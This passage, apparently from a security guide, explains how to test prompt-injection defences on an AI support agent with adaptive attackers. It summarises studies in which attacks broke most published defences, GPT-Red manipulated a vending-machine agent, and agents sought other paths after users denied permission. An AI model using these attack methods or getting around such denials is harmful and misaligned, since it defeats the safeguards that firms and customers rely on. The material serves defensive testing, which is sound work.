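- **Records:** Which records can it read, and how many in an hour?
- **Payments and changes:** What is the most it can do before a separate decision, and does the limit cover all customers together?
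- **Destinations:** Where can it send money, messages and files?
- **Other agents:** Which agents can it instruct, and do they treat its messages as trusted?
- **Credentials:** How long do they last, and who can cancel them at night?
- **Updates:** Could a tool that only reads data today gain the power to change it after an update?
- **The limits themselves:** Who can raise them, and can the agent do so?

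These limits can weaken without anyone deciding to remove them. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The firm should look for similar exceptions that were meant to be temporary, and for approvals given within a second or two.

Repeated refusals are another warning sign, since David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. An agent that nobody is attacking can also be refused repeatedly, because *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that agents look for another path when a user denies them permission. Anthropic's automated checker hands control back to a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and those limits would be a sensible starting point for the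 support agent.

Refunds that cluster just below the approval threshold suggest that someone has learned what it is. Very small refunds are harder to spot. An attacker could claim 1,000 false $20 refunds a day, which would just fit under the cap with the ordinary $10,000 of refunds. If the employee renewed the budget each morning without noticing, the firm would lose the original 3 units in 15 days. A check on large refunds would miss these false refunds, but a count of all refunds would show six times the usual number on the first day.

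## Test the defence with attackers who adapt to it

The firm now has a refund cap, three-quarters of a unit of reinforcement on Route A (the customer database) and one-quarter on Route C (the build server). It calculates that it should lose no more than 1.5 units to any attack. But that limit depends on the reinforcement working as well as the firm expects, and the firm can't know whether it does until someone tries to get past it.

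Developers often test an AI defence with a fixed list of old attacks. They plant each one in an e-mail or web page, let the agent read it and report the share that succeed. This test takes little effort to run or repeat, but the developers may have trained the defence on the same attacks or close copies. A low success rate may then show only that the defence blocks attacks like those it was trained on, and attackers can write different ones.

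Old attacks also stop working for reasons that have nothing to do with the defence. Nasr and colleagues found that the standard attack in AgentDojo, the set of everyday agent tasks described earlier, never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence added. Its 0% success rate against each of the seven defences they added to that model was therefore no evidence that any of them helped. An adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of tasks without a defence and in 47–81% with one, depending on the defence.

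### Twelve defences that had looked strong

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published attacks on 12 defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers.

| Type of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions that tell the model what to trust or repeat the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
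| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% or more, except PIGuard at 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

The attackers worked in a cycle. They proposed an attack, scored the result, kept the most promising attempts and revised them. Nasr and colleagues used four families of method, choosing for each defence the ones they thought most likely to work:

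- **Gradient methods** use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes in wording would help. They are unreliable on text, and the researchers used them against only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. The attacker had 32 sessions of five tries on each task.
- **Search** has a language model rewrite the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the defended system.
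- **Human attackers** took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The human attackers did best. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, at least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69%. The humans had an advantage because hundreds of people could try each scenario, while the program had one run. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

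These results have limits. The researchers tested each defence on the tasks its developers had used, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. They deliberately gave attackers generous computing power and told the search program how confident each filter was, which a thief writing to the support agent wouldn't normally learn. They also skipped CaMeL and similar designs, which fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because attacks on them would have failed in most of the chosen tasks.

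Failure rates also depend on the underlying model. The rates above 90% come from models that were easier to fool than GPT-5 Mini, on which no defence failed in more than 81% of tasks. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise the GPT-5 Mini rates, but they didn't test this.

### Why training on known attacks isn't enough

Researchers learned this lesson earlier with image classifiers, which can misread a picture after tiny changes to its pixels. As *AutoDojo* recounts, many defences did well against fixed attacks until Athalye, Carlini and Wagner adapted the attacks to them in 2018. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences whose developers had run their own adaptive tests. The value of a developer's adaptive test therefore depends on how hard the developer tries to break the defence.

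Nasr and colleagues report that image classifiers gained meaningful robustness from training on new attacks, optimised against the model as it learned. Training on a fixed collection of attacks soon failed, and even training on new ones protected the classifiers only against the kinds of attack used in training.

A firm can repeat this mistake after a red-team exercise. If testers find 50 attacks that work, the firm can train its filter on all 50, run them again and report that none succeeds. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) finds that such training remains brittle when the examples cover too few strategies. On one small model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, while the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time.

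OpenAI has tried to solve the problem by training attackers and defenders together. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an attacking model earns rewards for successful attacks, while the defending models earn rewards for resisting those attacks and finishing their original tasks. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of tricks, so the researchers trained it against many defenders.

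OpenAI then used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6. On one difficult class of attack, the new model resisted 95.9% of attempts, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. It also resisted every human-written attack in a collection from a 2025 competition, though that collection is a fixed list. In tests with strong attacks, datasets and a whole field of work that the researchers had kept out of training, resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Training with an adaptive attacker clearly helped, but these lower figures are a better guide to what a new attacker could do.

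### Developers' tests in 2026

Wallace and colleagues also tested their attacker, GPT-Red, on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talked to customers, set prices and ordered stock. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. A test on one machine can't establish a success rate, but the agent was in much the same position as the firm's support agent, because it took messages from strangers and could act on them with the company's money.

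Google DeepMind's test gives more detail about how results depend on the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 attacking agents in eight teams, which shared notes and could see each other's best attempts. Together the agents had up to 320 queries for each of 100 scenarios. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon ran both the attackers and the defending agent, the defender resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries and in 66% after all 320. For the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 34% and 10%.

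Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the protections outside the model, and the attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, which a model might resist less firmly than harmful ones. In a separate test with the usual protections on and AgentDojo's tasks, a version of the swarm run by a weaker model broke 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries, while the best public attack program they could find broke 2. These results are more reassuring, but they cover only one defending model and few queries.

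*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A much simpler control, ordinary software that checked the model's replies before sending them, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But finding a known secret is easier than recognising a false refund claim, so a similar check might protect the support agent less well.

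### A test procedure

The firm could test each route as follows:

1. **State the attacker's limits.** For the support agent, testers might know the whole design, use 100 customer accounts and spend up to $10,000. They would see only what a customer sees.
2. **Attack an undefended copy first.** If the testers can't break it, they are too weak to say anything about the defence.
3. **Let testers study the defence and redesign their attacks.** They should look for its weakest part. Progent, for example, limits an agent's tool calls with ordinary software but can have a language model write the rules, so Narisetty and colleagues aimed their attack at that model.
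4. **Record the effort.** Note every query, hour and dollar, including those spent on failures, and plot the share of tasks broken against the amount spent.
5. **Check what actually happened.** Look in the payment system, not just at the agent's reply or an automated score. One of Nasr and colleagues' attacking programs learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which said little about the defence.
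6. **Report every task separately,** with the worst result beside the average.
7. **Test again after each change** to the model, the tools, the permissions or the filter, and whenever a much stronger attacking model appears.

Attackers can succeed much more often when they know how a defence works. The defence MELON runs an agent a second time with a different request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. A search program without this information succeeded in 76% of tasks with one model. When given the information, it generated attacks that behaved differently in the two runs and succeeded in 95%.

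The task a defence protects worst matters because attackers can choose it. *AutoDojo* divided AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had specified. Against the PIGuard filter on one model, attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user gave full instructions, and in 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to whatever the agent read. The average was 28%. A support agent that decides what to do from a customer's e-mail is closer to the 54.2% case, so the average would understate its risk by about half.

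In the last step, the firm can still use a fixed list of old attacks, running them after every update to check that an old weakness hasn't returned. But it shouldn't report the result as the chance that the defence will resist a new attack.

### What a test without successes can show

Suppose testers make n independent tries, each with probability p of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of this is

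p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

After 300 failed attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. To bring that upper limit down to 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 attacks without a success.

A low success rate per attempt can also be misleading, because attackers can keep trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5% per try, an attacker who made 300 independent tries would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. NIST argues that such competitions better measure how defences would hold up against real adversaries, but a firm still has to convert the rate per attempt into a risk per attacker.

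Even comparing two success rates can mislead when people choose how often to try. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, 9.3% of attempts on one task succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 23.8% succeeded with the PromptGuard filter. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers that much. Different people may have taken part, or some may have practised on the undefended version first.

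The formula also assumes that tries are like random draws, but an adaptive attacker's tries are not. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers who could learn from each result succeeded more often than those who made the same number of separate tries, especially with a large budget. In Jain, Hartmann and Li's *Adaptive Adversaries*, counting only the attacker's first message gave success rates of 0–1%, so a test that stops there is far from complete.

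Attackers also learn from one target to the next. Kurakin and colleagues started their swarm without any known strategies. After 150 queries, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 35% of scenarios when the swarm couldn't save what had worked in earlier scenarios, and in 5% when it could. Scenarios were no longer independent trials when the swarm could reuse what it had saved.

It's better to count campaigns, where a campaign is one tester or team starting afresh with a full budget and freedom to learn. If ten independent campaigns fail, the same formula gives an upper limit of 26% on the success rate. This is far less impressive than "no success in 3,000 attempts", but it is a fairer summary of the evidence. The firm would need 59 failed campaigns to bring the limit down to 5%.

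Even that limit applies only to attackers like the testers. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests against Gemini 4 Argon, three weaker Gemini models did not succeed in any of 100 scenarios within 150 queries. The formula would put the upper limit at about 3%, but the strongest attacker succeeded in 13 of the same scenarios.

An automated attacker can also fail because it gets no feedback to learn from. *RAISED* (2026) describes a defence against which an attacking program earned no reward in most settings, so it could not tell which attempts were better. The paper sensibly does not count this as evidence that the defence can resist adaptive attacks. Older attacking programs may be especially poor tests of new models. Kurakin and colleagues cite *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) for the finding that optimisation methods work less well on larger, more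 recent models.

### Defences that mislead the tester

Some defences change their responses when they detect probing. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues studied such defences for image classifiers in *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023). The attacker sees only the label the classifier gives each picture. It makes small changes to a picture, checks whether the label changes, and gradually works out how to disguise one kind of picture as another. If a query resembles earlier suspicious ones, the defence returns the second most likely label, which misdirects the attacker's search.

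The researchers trained attackers and defences to adjust their own settings by trial and error. The table shows how often two attack methods, HSJA and BAGS, succeeded within 5,000 queries on a standard set of small photographs.

| Attack | Defence | HSJA | BAGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 100% | 5% |
| Original | Fixed misdirection | 7% | 0% |
| Adaptive | Fixed misdirection | 85% | 93% |
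| Adaptive | Adaptive misdirection, attacker's best result | 23% | 5% |

Fixed misdirection would have looked excellent if tested only with the original attacks, but it failed most of the time against adaptive attackers. Only a defence that also adapted kept the attackers' success rate low. Across all the classifiers in the study, attackers' highest success rates against adaptive defences ranged from 1% to 36%. On the classifier in the table, accuracy on harmless pictures fell by at most about a third of a percentage point, so ordinary users lost almost nothing.

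Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also found that training a classifier on attacks added only limited protection. They describe its practical effect as "a tax on the attacker", who needs more queries to get the same result.

The support agent can't copy this defence directly. A thief can see whether a refund has arrived, and a false answer would harm any honest customer whose message looked suspicious. The study also allowed only one attack at a time, while fraudsters can probe from many accounts at once. But the firm can limit what attackers learn from refusals by sending the same neutral reply whichever check failed. One earlier attack in the study used rejections as a guide to raise HSJA's success rate against a fixed defence from 15% to 50%.

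### Report what an attack costs

A security manager could object that any defence will fail against an attacker with unlimited time and money. Burglars can cut through any safe, but people still buy safes and choose them partly by how long the cutting takes. *AutoDojo* makes a related criticism of Nasr and colleagues' work, calling it a valuable stress test that is hard to reproduce or scale up because people often helped create the attacks.

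The attacks did not need enormous resources, which weakens the objection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search program's median successful attack took 13 queries without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out the tasks where the search failed, so they somewhat understate the number of queries needed. Simply calling both defences "broken" would hide the fact that Spotlighting added almost nothing to the median, while PIGuard more than tripled it.

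*AutoDojo* used a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence is in place, sees only whether an attack succeeds and has six rounds of revision. With GPT-4o mini as the target, this attacker raised the success rate from zero to 28% against PIGuard, but reached only 7.7% against Progent. A test with a modest attacker can therefore expose some defences while still showing that others hold up better.

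The firm should report the whole curve of success against cost instead of choosing one budget. If S(b) is the chance that an attacker who spends b succeeds, and G is the gain from success, the expected profit is

S(b) × G − b.

Suppose tests of the support agent gave the following results. The last two columns show the profit before and after the firm introduced its $30,000 refund cap.

| Amount spent | Chance of success | Profit if G = $300,000 | Profit if G = $30,000 |
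|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5% | $14,900 | $1,400 |
| $1,000 | 20% | $59,000 | $5,000 |
| $10,000 | 50% | $140,000 | $5,000 |

Attackers had good reason to spend $10,000 before the cap, but in these figures they now gain nothing by spending more than $1,000. The firm can therefore expect less determined attacks as well as smaller losses. A firm that reported only the 50% figure would miss both this change in incentive and the fact that the attack is still profitable.

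Curves like this should be dated, because the same attack may cost a tenth as much next year. They also shouldn't imply that the success rate stops rising where the test stopped. In Kurakin and colleagues' test, attackers broke Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios with 150 queries and in 34% with the full budget, but the test doesn't show whether another 320 queries would have raised the rate further.

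### Use the results to change the design

Test results should replace the firm's guesses about how well its reinforcement works. If k of n campaigns succeed, a simple estimate of the chance of success is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

The extra 1 and 2 prevent a short test from producing a probability of zero. If all ten campaigns in a test fail, for example, the estimate is 8%.

Suppose the firm tests the database, where it expected three-quarters of a unit of reinforcement to leave attackers a 25% chance of success. In 20 campaigns, testers succeed 8 times. The estimate is 9/22, or 41%, and the expected loss from an attack there is 2.5 units instead of 1.5. With only 20 campaigns, the true chance could be as high as about 60%. If the reinforcement is weaker by the same proportion at every level, the best placements are:

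| Chance of success at the tested level | Share on A | Share on C | Largest loss after moving protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (the original assumption) | 75% | 25% | 1.5 |
| 41% (the estimate) | 89% | 11% | 1.8 |
| 60% (the upper limit) | 100% | 0% | 2.8 |

The firm could move to the second placement now and pay for more campaigns to find out whether it needs the third. It shouldn't multiply the 41% by the database's old 10% share of attacks, since attackers may hear about the weakness too.

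If testers can choose their own route and earn more for doing more damage, their choices also give some evidence about where real attackers would go. If most of them attack the database, the firm should raise its estimate of the share of attackers who could switch. But paid testers don't face arrest or have to sell what they steal, so their choices are only a rough guide.

The firm should decide what counts as failure before testing starts, when nobody yet has a result to defend. Suitable rules would be:

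- A route fails if the estimated chance of success, at a cost that attackers could profitably pay, times the damage exceeds the loss the firm has agreed to accept. A good average across other routes doesn't offset this.
- A hard limit fails after one success. If a tester gets the agent to pay more than the cap or to read another customer's records, the limit doesn't work as designed, and no success rate is low enough to excuse it.
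- A filter fails if adaptive attackers do as well with it as without it, at about the same cost. The firm may keep it to stop careless attackers but should give it no credit in the placement.
- A test in which nobody could break the undefended copy is inconclusive, and the firm should repeat it with stronger testers.

After a failure, the people who repair the defence will know which attacks it has to stop. The firm should therefore give the repaired version to testers who are free to invent new attacks, and should not show some of these testers the earlier results.
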